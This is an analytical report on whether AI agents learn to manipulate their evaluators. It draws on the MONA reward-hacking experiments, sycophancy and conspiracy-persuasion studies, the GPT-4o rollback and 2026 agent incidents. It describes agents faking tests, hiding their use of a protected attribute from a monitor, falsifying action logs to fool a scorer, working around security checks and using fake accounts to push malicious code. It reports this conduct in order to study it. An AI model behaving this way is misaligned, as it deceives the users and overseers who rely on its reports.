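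METR's checks also required a lot of human work, because several people review each run that language models or keyword searches flag as suspicious. An ordinary evaluator has far less time. If someone reviews work ten times as fast as they could do it, a 110-minute task takes 11 minutes to review and an 11.3-hour task takes 68 minutes. A rater with ten minutes, the limit in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, could review nearly all of the shorter task and about a seventh of the longer one.

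### Credit for later rewards

A longer task horizon limits what the evaluator can check. The optimization horizon affects what training rewards, and the most direct experiments on it come from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared two ways of giving credit for the same behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards of later steps. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits a step only with its own score:

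score for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base it on what happens afterwards. An agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer at the time.

The researchers built three environments in which a sequence of steps could earn a high reward in an unwanted way. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited earlier steps for a reward.

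| Environment | Intended behavior | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then a program that solves the problem | Easy tests, worse programs | Better tests and programs |
| Loan applications | Decide without using nationality | Hidden use of nationality | No use of nationality |
| Grid with a camera | Push one box into a hole | Blocks the camera and pushes in two | Pushes in one |

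The programming environment resembles the web shop, where the assistant might choose how to measure its own fix. In the first step, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests and earns reward if they are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the whole problem. In the second step, it writes a program and earns reward for passing those tests. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits easy tests with 1.9 and thorough tests with 1.5. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it gives the model no reason to prefer easy tests.

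The ordinary model earned more reward during training than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality held-out tests, which measured the intended reward. A developer who saw only the training reward would have picked the worse model. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

In the loan environment, the agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, though the monitor flagged almost nothing. The agent had learned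 to describe the same finances more critically for one nationality than for another. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance fell sharply. Under MONA, the agent scored about as well as possible without that information.

One run suggests that the agent did not learn to hide nationality in order to outwit the monitor. In that run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that training strengthened this tendency. Another analysis showed that the agent began with a trick that needed little coordination between its two steps and later found a better one that needed more. This is limited evidence that further optimization can lead to more elaborate schemes.

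Only the grid experiment compared a range of planning horizons. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box enter the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. The second box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With perfect approval, agents with short horizons did the task as intended, and agents with longer ones blocked the camera. With unreliable approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon that gave good performance without blocking the camera. The researchers built the flaw into a toy environment, and the agent was not a language model.

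These experiments show that extending the horizon over which an agent is credited for rewards can, by itself, lead it to tamper with a measurement. None included a person the agent could persuade. MONA doesn't help with sycophancy or any other single action that earns an undeserved reward, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They say that asking the agent to explain its plan first can make single-step cheating more likely. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider today's risks limited. The method may also reduce performance, since it gives agents no reason to learn strategies whose benefits no overseer foresees.

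### Rewards that wait for the consequences

One remedy for lies such as the false booking confirmation is to delay the rating until the consequences are known. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an AI system's action before they rate the action.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this risky for future systems, and one of their experiments shows why. In the loan environment, they replaced the overseer's advance approval with the result of having a frozen copy of the decision-maker judge the rewritten application. Each step was still trained only on its own reward, yet the hidden use of nationality returned, because the rewritten application could influence the frozen copy's decision. An agent can learn in the same way to manipulate anything that acts on its output and then determines its reward.

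A user is in a similar position to that frozen copy. If the user rates the assistant a week after the booking, lying about the flight no longer helps it, but it could still earn a better rating by lowering the user's expectations or taking credit for good luck. Williams and colleagues already showed this incentive over a single exchange, in an experiment where users rated the assistant higher after it had encouraged them to do something harmful.

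Collecting ratings later is probably an improvement when the consequences are plain, as with a flight or a double charge, because the assistant has little left to influence. It is more dangerous for advice about relationships or careers, where the assistant can affect both the outcome and how the user understands it. Delayed feedback also costs more to collect, and fewer users will provide it.

Most human feedback still covers one answer or one session. Paid raters usually compare finished answers, and a thumbs-up applies to a single reply. This limits manipulation in which an agent accepts a lower rating now to win a reviewer's trust for later, but it doesn't prevent manipulation within a long session. If an agent works for a day and receives one grade at the end, ordinary reinforcement learning credits that grade to everything the agent did that day, including how it chose that morning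 to measure its own success. Longer tasks therefore lengthen the optimization horizon unless the developer grades them in parts.

### Plans or muddle

Longer work might also make a model's failures more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

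Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a value of 0 means a model always fails in the same way and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

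The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task where small models learned to imitate an optimization procedure, larger versions reduced bias faster than variance. Averaging many answers reduced variance, but an agent cannot average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

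This suggests that long-term strategic manipulation is less likely, because it requires an agent to stick to its plan. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of abandoning its effort to win over a reviewer before each later rating. This has the same effect as discounting each later rating by a further 10 percent. In the earlier break-even calculation, that discount raised the number of ratings needed for the smaller gain from 7 to 13.

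The results of Hägele and colleagues are a weaker argument against expecting false reports, because they measured the consistency of a model's work rather than of its reports about that work. A coding agent can fail in 30 different ways and write "the tests pass" every time. They also chose tasks with clear right answers and think the rewards behind those tasks were sound. Where the training objective itself is wrong, they expect the part of the error that repeats across attempts to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model is better at pursuing whatever training rewarded. Evaluator manipulation is a case of a wrong objective, since training rewards approval even when the work doesn't deserve it.

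Incoherence is also a proportion, the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while failures become rarer. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and incoherence rises from 50 to 70 percent, systematic error falls from 0.20 to 0.06. That would be an improvement, but a rise in incoherence alone doesn't show that systematic error has fallen.

### Agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents behaved far more purposefully than the word "incoherent" suggests. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark whose creators estimated that about 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted route. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to communicate, and about 700 of some 1,200 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra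 and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

Part of this behavior comes close to strategic evaluator manipulation. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. They wrongly believed that a model would read those records to check whether they had followed the rules, so this was metagaming about an AI evaluator. In every case the investigators saw, the agents explained the tampering as a way to trick the scorer, not people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them small tests of the technique.

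The incident is also a counterexample to the idea that agents become incoherent on long tasks. Many agents pursued one unwanted goal for days, divided the work and put their own tasks at risk to help the others, although their coordination sometimes broke down. Hägele and colleagues tested older models that worked alone on problems that mostly had solutions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that same month, describes a related problem in general terms. OpenAI had been using a model internally, on a limited basis, that was built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this, so the company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that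 reviews the whole course of the work. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

Some of these failures can be explained without strategy. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and that training them to remember improved their behavior. In one case, the model openly told the user that it was working around a security check, which is disobedience but hardly manipulation.

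Long sessions also produce more incidents simply because they contain more actions. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of being a serious violation, a session of 50 actions contains at least one violation about 5 percent of the time, and a session of 2,000 actions about 86 percent of the time. This increase occurs even if the model is no more inclined to commit violations. Comparing models fairly therefore requires rates per action as well as per session.

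Incident reports can show that a behavior is possible outside an experiment designed to produce it, and they sometimes include what the agents wrote at the time. They are poor evidence of how common the behavior is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion or for use of the shared message board. They had six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model involved, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that the model could have misled them without their noticing.

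The cause is even harder to establish. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for independent investigations into the causes, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behavior, and into whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Investigators with access to the training runs could also compare runs that credited rewards over shorter periods with runs that used longer ones. If agents trained with longer periods tampered more often on the same tasks, that would be much better evidence about the optimization horizon than a count of incidents.

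## Evidence from products on market correction

Customers, like investigators, can find faults in an AI system from outside the company that makes it. Because customers use these systems every day and can stop paying for them, an optimist can argue that companies look for defects and fix them to avoid losing business. A programmer who finds out that a coding assistant reports repairs it never made can switch to a rival's assistant the same afternoon, and may well tell other programmers why.

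Developers also have a reason to eliminate evaluator manipulation even if no customer complains, because training on misleading reports that were rated highly makes their models worse at programming. On this view, the risk need not grow with persuasive skill, because a convincing assistant that does bad work still loses to one that does good work.

This argument is strong for work whose results the customer eventually sees, such as a bug fix or a flight booking, and weaker when the customer never learns the results.

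### Faults that buyers never see

A shopper can judge the color of a shirt before buying it and the food in a restaurant after eating it. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after use, except at great expense. Economists call products that depend on such qualities credence goods, because the buyer must trust the seller about them. One of their examples was removing an appendix. The patient recovers whether or not the appendix was diseased, and the surgeon who recommended the operation also earns the fee. A patient who never learns that the operation was unnecessary has no reason to choose another surgeon next time.

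Personal advice from a chatbot is often a credence good. Suppose someone asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel with their sister. The chatbot takes their side, and they don't apologize. If the sister stays distant, they have no sign that another answer might have brought her back.

Flattery is harder to correct than needless surgery in one respect, because users may rate an assistant higher for taking their side. The company could then mistake the higher ratings for a better product. An unnecessary operation leaves the patient no happier than a necessary one, so it does not improve the surgeon's reviews. The optimistic argument assumes that defects make customers less satisfied, and experiments can test that assumption.

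### Assistants that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

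The table gives the estimated difference that approval made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the answer | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
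| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The answers that made people less willing to make amends also earned better ratings. People rated the quality of these answers 9 to 15 percent higher, and in the first and third experiments they rated their own likelihood of returning about 13 percent higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50 percent after an approving one.

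Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers labeled it as AI-written, but it influenced their judgment as much as the same reply labeled as human-written. A friendly tone did not significantly change how participants rated a reply's quality or whether they wanted to return. A company therefore cannot count on a friendly tone to win back the approval it loses by disagreeing with people.

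According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants considered the approving and disapproving versions equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in the same article that users know models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centered and morally dogmatic. If he is right, users are unaware of the effect that matters for market correction.

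The experiments probably overestimate how much honesty lowers ratings. In an earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the disapproving chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful assistant that asked how the sister might see things could lower ratings much less. The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also recorded only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

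### How common is it?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from several companies. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned about 48 percentage points more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51 percent of the Reddit cases where the forum had not, and endorsed 47 percent of actions that involved harm, deception or illegality. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of these three numbers. It is not a ratio, because the researchers used zero as the human rate for the Reddit cases, and no rate can be 49 percent higher than zero.

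That figure is zero because the sample included only posts that the forum had condemned, and critics have questioned the comparison with strangers on the internet. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to the journal *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals". In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and her co-authors accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They add that the results held when they used paid online workers as the baseline.

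The objection has some force, because people expect a close friend to take their side, and an assistant that does the same isn't obviously defective if the user wanted that. But the participants believed they were getting an objective opinion, much as the patient believes the surgeon is giving a diagnosis.

One test needs no human baseline because it presents the same moral conflict to a model from each side. *When the market asks no price* reports that on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this kind of sycophancy, models affirmed both sides in 48 percent of cases. Sometimes both parties have a point, but a model that agrees with whoever is asking in about half of conflicts gives them little information.

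### Ratings from people whom a chatbot has misled

Faults other than flattery can raise ratings. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked with a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

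The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. About 27 percent of the chatbot's supporting claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 12 percent when it argued against one. But the people it had misled gave it higher ratings:

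| Rating | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1 to 7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally biased. The gap in trust was small, and in the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, a gap of the same size could have been due to chance. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite pattern for all four experiments combined, with better ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and the paper does not explain the conflict. Still, the separate results clearly show that participants in each of the first two experiments found the misleading chatbot more informative.

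One likely reason is that people learn more new things from a false story than from the familiar official one. Another is that the participants already half believed their theory, so the honest chatbot had to contradict them. The researchers told the models which side to argue, so the experiments show how people rate a misleading chatbot, not how often ordinary products mislead people.

Afterwards, a second chatbot corrected the false claims for the participants who had been misled. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. So people can change their minds when someone tells them about the fault. But the participants had rated the first chatbot before they knew, as users do when a product asks for a rating at the end of a conversation.

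Checking individual claims would miss some of these faults. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favor of the theories fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while its effect against them hardly changed. Some of the remaining effect in favor came from true facts that the chatbot chose selectively or presented without context. Across the first three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favor of a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points.

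### How many users have to notice

An invented example shows when flattery costs a company more than it gains. Suppose an honest assistant keeps 60 percent of its users from one month to the next. A flattering assistant keeps 68 percent of the users who don't notice the flattery, which is the 13 percent advantage from Cheng's experiments applied to actual behavior. It keeps only 30 percent of those who notice. If q is the share of users who notice, flattery pays as long as

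0.68 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q > 0.60

This is true when q is below about 21 percent. If 55 percent of the users who notice stay, flattery is still a net gain until about 62 percent notice.

Users will almost certainly notice a false bug report (q is close to 1), so customers favor the honest assistant. They may rarely notice that advice about a quarrel is one-sided (q may be close to 0). A more persuasive assistant lowers q, so pressure from customers could weaken as models improve, unless someone other than the user detects the problem.

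Williams and colleagues show that training on such ratings can produce the same result. Within a few rounds of training on simulated user feedback, their model was encouraging some users to return to drugs. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's scores on standard tests. The researchers also used another model to discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this ended the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead. The researchers remark that users would probably have discovered the false confirmations eventually. Customers might not notice that the assistant is steering them away from booking.

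### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company described it in posts on April 29 and May 2. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each looked beneficial by itself, so the company combined them. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

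Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and behavior, safety tests, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Expert testers on staff also talk with each new version and judge whether it feels right. For the sycophantic update, the automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

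The A/B test counted thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. It was a weak check because training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks. Any test that reuses a training signal has this weakness, since flattery that wins clicks in training also wins them in the test.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished on Friday.
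- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to limit the damage.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and to hold back a model over concerns about its behavior even when A/B test results looked good.

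In November 2025, The New York Times published a less flattering account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled them when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. The two accounts agree that the testers had doubts but differ on how clearly the testers expressed them.

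Some users disliked the update, including one who complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions anyone who wanted the April version back. But Fortune (2026) reports that devoted users, who had already saved GPT-4o once, protested again when OpenAI later said it would retire the model altogether on February 13, 2026. They complained in part that its successor, GPT-5.2, had a colder personality. By OpenAI's count, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people.

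### Did the market correct it?

On one reading, the market did correct the problem. OpenAI began to withdraw a faulty product four days after starting its release, published an explanation within the week, and changed its procedures. Press attention was part of the pressure. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" and said that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. He welcomed the second post two days later and compared it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o despite objections from its most devoted users, which suggests that users' attachment doesn't always keep a product available.

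On the other reading, the public caught only a version crude enough to laugh at. In OpenAI's account, customers leaving had little to do with the correction. Users in the A/B test liked the model, and the company changed course after seeing early use and feedback from a much larger public. If the same changes had made the model only a little more agreeable, and it had never told users they were divine, the A/B test result would have been just as encouraging and the public might not have noticed a problem.

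Some evidence suggests that milder sycophancy existed before the update and after its rollback. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times report, says that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a GPT-4o version from November 2024, and all 11 affirmed users more often than people did. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but on ELEPHANT the model remained substantially sycophantic when people asked for personal advice.

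The rollback alone cannot settle the question, because a company won't roll back a fault that nobody notices. Tests by outsiders are better evidence, and they favor the second reading, at least for models up to GPT-5, though they depend on contested judgments about how often an adviser should agree. A company's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help less than it seems, because users who never learn that the advice was bad stay satisfied. OpenAI's promise to measure sycophancy directly before release is more useful, because the measurement doesn't depend on users noticing the problem.

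### Pressure towards correction

Business customers are probably the strongest source of market correction, because many of them check results against something other than their own impressions. A company that uses an agent to write software has tests, logs and customer complaints to check against. OpenAI was such a customer in 2026, when it paused internal use of its long-running model after seeing how it behaved. But professionals also miss influence on questions without a clear answer, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did when the coding agent steered their choices.

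Having to answer to others may make people more careful. In Costello's fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking with a chatbot. Three of the four chatbots raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, but participants became only slightly more willing to post in support of them. Employees who must defend an AI system's conclusion to a client may be similarly cautious, though nobody has tested this.

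Journalists and courts respond to harm they can describe. In August 2025, PolitiFact reports, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Cases like this can change how a company treats users in crisis. They will do little for the person who never apologized to their sister, because neither that person nor a lawyer could show what harm the chatbot's answer had done.

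Regulators could act without waiting for a complaint. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues described sycophancy as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce its effects. They proposed that regulators require behavioral audits before release. An audit works for credence goods as a second surgeon's opinion does, because the auditor sees many cases and has no stake in pleasing the user.

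Rival companies put pressure on one another only if buyers can tell their products apart. Costello's fourth experiment tested the ordinary versions of four leading models, which were told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
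| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, which shows that a company can build a leading model that resists such instructions. This also suggests that companies differ enough to matter to a careful buyer. But an ordinary user would struggle to see the differences because, of the other three chatbots, the one that made the fewest false claims was also the most convincing.

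The fixes take little effort. Adding one instruction reduced GPT-4o's effect in favor of conspiracy theories by about two thirds, and Cheng's team found that making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical of the user. When companies don't adopt such a fix, they probably either haven't measured the problem or expect users to dislike the result.

### Pressure against it

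Companies have commercial reasons to expect that dislike. The Decoder, also drawing on the Times report, writes that OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025. GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Here competition, which the optimistic argument relies on, pushed towards a more engaging product. An engaging product need not be sycophantic, but the April A/B test could not distinguish the two.

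Users may also engage more when chatbots fail worst. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions that people develop in conversations with AI, cites work by Moore and co-authors, which found that conversations were longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or attributed grand significance to them. People already absorbed in a delusion may both talk longer and draw out more agreement from the chatbot, so this correlation doesn't show that the replies prolonged the conversations.

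Advertising would strengthen the incentive. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and the longer conversations use more of the company's computing power. A company funded by advertising earns more from the three hours. No experiment described here compares subscription products with advertising-funded ones, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion chatbots, treats risks inferred from product incentives as hypotheses to test.

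Attachment is better documented, and the protests over GPT-4o show how strong it can be. The users who protested knew the model's reputation and wanted it anyway, so telling them about the fault would not have moved them to a rival. They correspond to the users in the invented example who notice and stay. Disappointing them posed little risk to OpenAI's business because they made up 0.1 percent of its daily users. At a company that sells companionship, people like them could make up most of the business.

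## Forecasts and expert surveys

Researchers and executives were predicting manipulative AI systems before most of the experiments on them were run, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions. A prediction can concern persuasive skill, how often models attempt manipulation, or how often evaluators fail to notice it. These should be judged separately because they have not changed together. Persuasive skill has clearly risen. Models attempt manipulation often in some tests but rarely in ordinary use, and the evidence that evaluators are getting worse at noticing it is thin and disputed.

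### Steinhardt's conditions for deception

The most detailed early prediction is in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. He defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor, instead of doing the task, because that earns equal or better reward. The definition doesn't require intent, so it is nearly the same as evaluator manipulation. He expected new behavior to appear when a complicated strategy began to earn more than a simple one, and he named three developments that would favor deception:

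- **More data.** More ratings teach a model its annotators' blind spots, and more text teaches it what people know and which sources they might check.
- **Longer conversations.** A model can work out one person's politics, background and fears, where a short exchange allows only tricks that work on the average person.
- **A wider scope of action.** An agent on the internet can change the evidence itself. In Steinhardt's example, a model earns more for agreeing with an annotator and for citing a source, so it creates fake accounts, posts the annotator's mistaken belief on a forum and links to it.

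Steinhardt also worried about optimization, by which he meant choosing among many possible actions for their long-term consequences. An assistant that has to make its user successful over several years might gradually persuade the user to accept an easier standard of success. He estimated a more than 50 percent probability that deception and optimization would both lead to reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend) in future models.

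Steinhardt's prediction was about attempts, and it broadly came true. In one Google DeepMind training run, about 90 percent of a model's answers came to impersonate the judge. But Steinhardt gave no deadline and no minimum amount of reward hacking, so the forecast could not have been proven false by any particular date.

Steinhardt's conditions are more informative, and the one that best matches later events is a wider scope of action. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an incident in late July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It submitted the code from a fake account, endorsed it from a second one, emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval, and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions.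 People noticed and stopped it. The people it tried to mislead were not its evaluators, but it used fake accounts much as Steinhardt had imagined three years earlier.

The condition about data has weaker support. Wen and colleagues' model often wrote programs that passed the few tests raters wrote, but only ten people judged them. Longer conversations are mostly untested, since those in the large persuasion experiments lasted minutes.

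Steinhardt also calculated when deception would pay. On a scale from 1 to 7, he supposed that a good answer earns 6, an undetected deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. If p is the chance of escaping detection, deception pays when

6.5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6, which is the same as p > 0.91

He concluded that models might not attempt obvious deception until they were already very good at it, and that attempts could then increase quickly. Because the chance of success varies between tasks, he expected attempts to begin on the tasks where deception is easiest.

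Steinhardt's 91 percent threshold is calculated correctly, but it is a poor guide to false reports because it assumes that the model could have given a good answer. If the model can't do the task, and an honest admission gets a rating of 3, deception has the higher expected rating when its chance of success is above 36 percent. The 91 percent figure also assumes deception that nobody could mistake for an error, such as creating fake accounts. A false "the tests pass" may look like a mistake and get a 2 when the rater catches it, which lowers the threshold to 22 percent. Models therefore have a reason to bluff about failed tasks long before they become expert deceivers. Evaluators will probably see many clumsy attempts before skilled ones, which is better for them than the sudden change Steinhardt feared.

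### Altman's prediction about persuasion

On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). *AI Worship* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the prediction and added "Clearly true". Altman was predicting only skill, and didn't say whether models would try to persuade anyone without instructions or whether people would notice.

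The part of the prediction about persuasion has come true for short text conversations about policy. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. The lead disappeared when the model had to write at human length and speed. The prediction could count as unfulfilled if a superhuman persuader must win under equal conditions, but that standard seems too strict because real chatbots don't work under those limits.

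Whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on when the latter arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers put human-level machine intelligence in 2047. By that estimate, superhuman persuasion came about two decades earlier. Altman himself now gives a much earlier date. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that AI had reached the point of surpassing humans, though an expert disputed that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident proved it. In September he told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). If he is right, the June 2026 persuasion results preceded general superhuman ability by about a month. This part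 of the forecast can't be judged until people agree on what general intelligence means.

Altman made a vaguer prediction in October 2025, in the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He worried that if the whole world talks to one model, it might learn to influence people without any intention, so that "it just subtly convinces you of something". He didn't specify a belief, an effect size or a date, so nobody can grade the prediction. The effect would also be hard to test for, because if everyone used the same model, there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

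His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". The persuasion experiments partly support Cowen, since most of the models' effect had faded months later. But this fading does little to protect a rater who judges an answer immediately.

### The raters in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable models. It does not assign a probability to each event, but they wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge it as a forecast.

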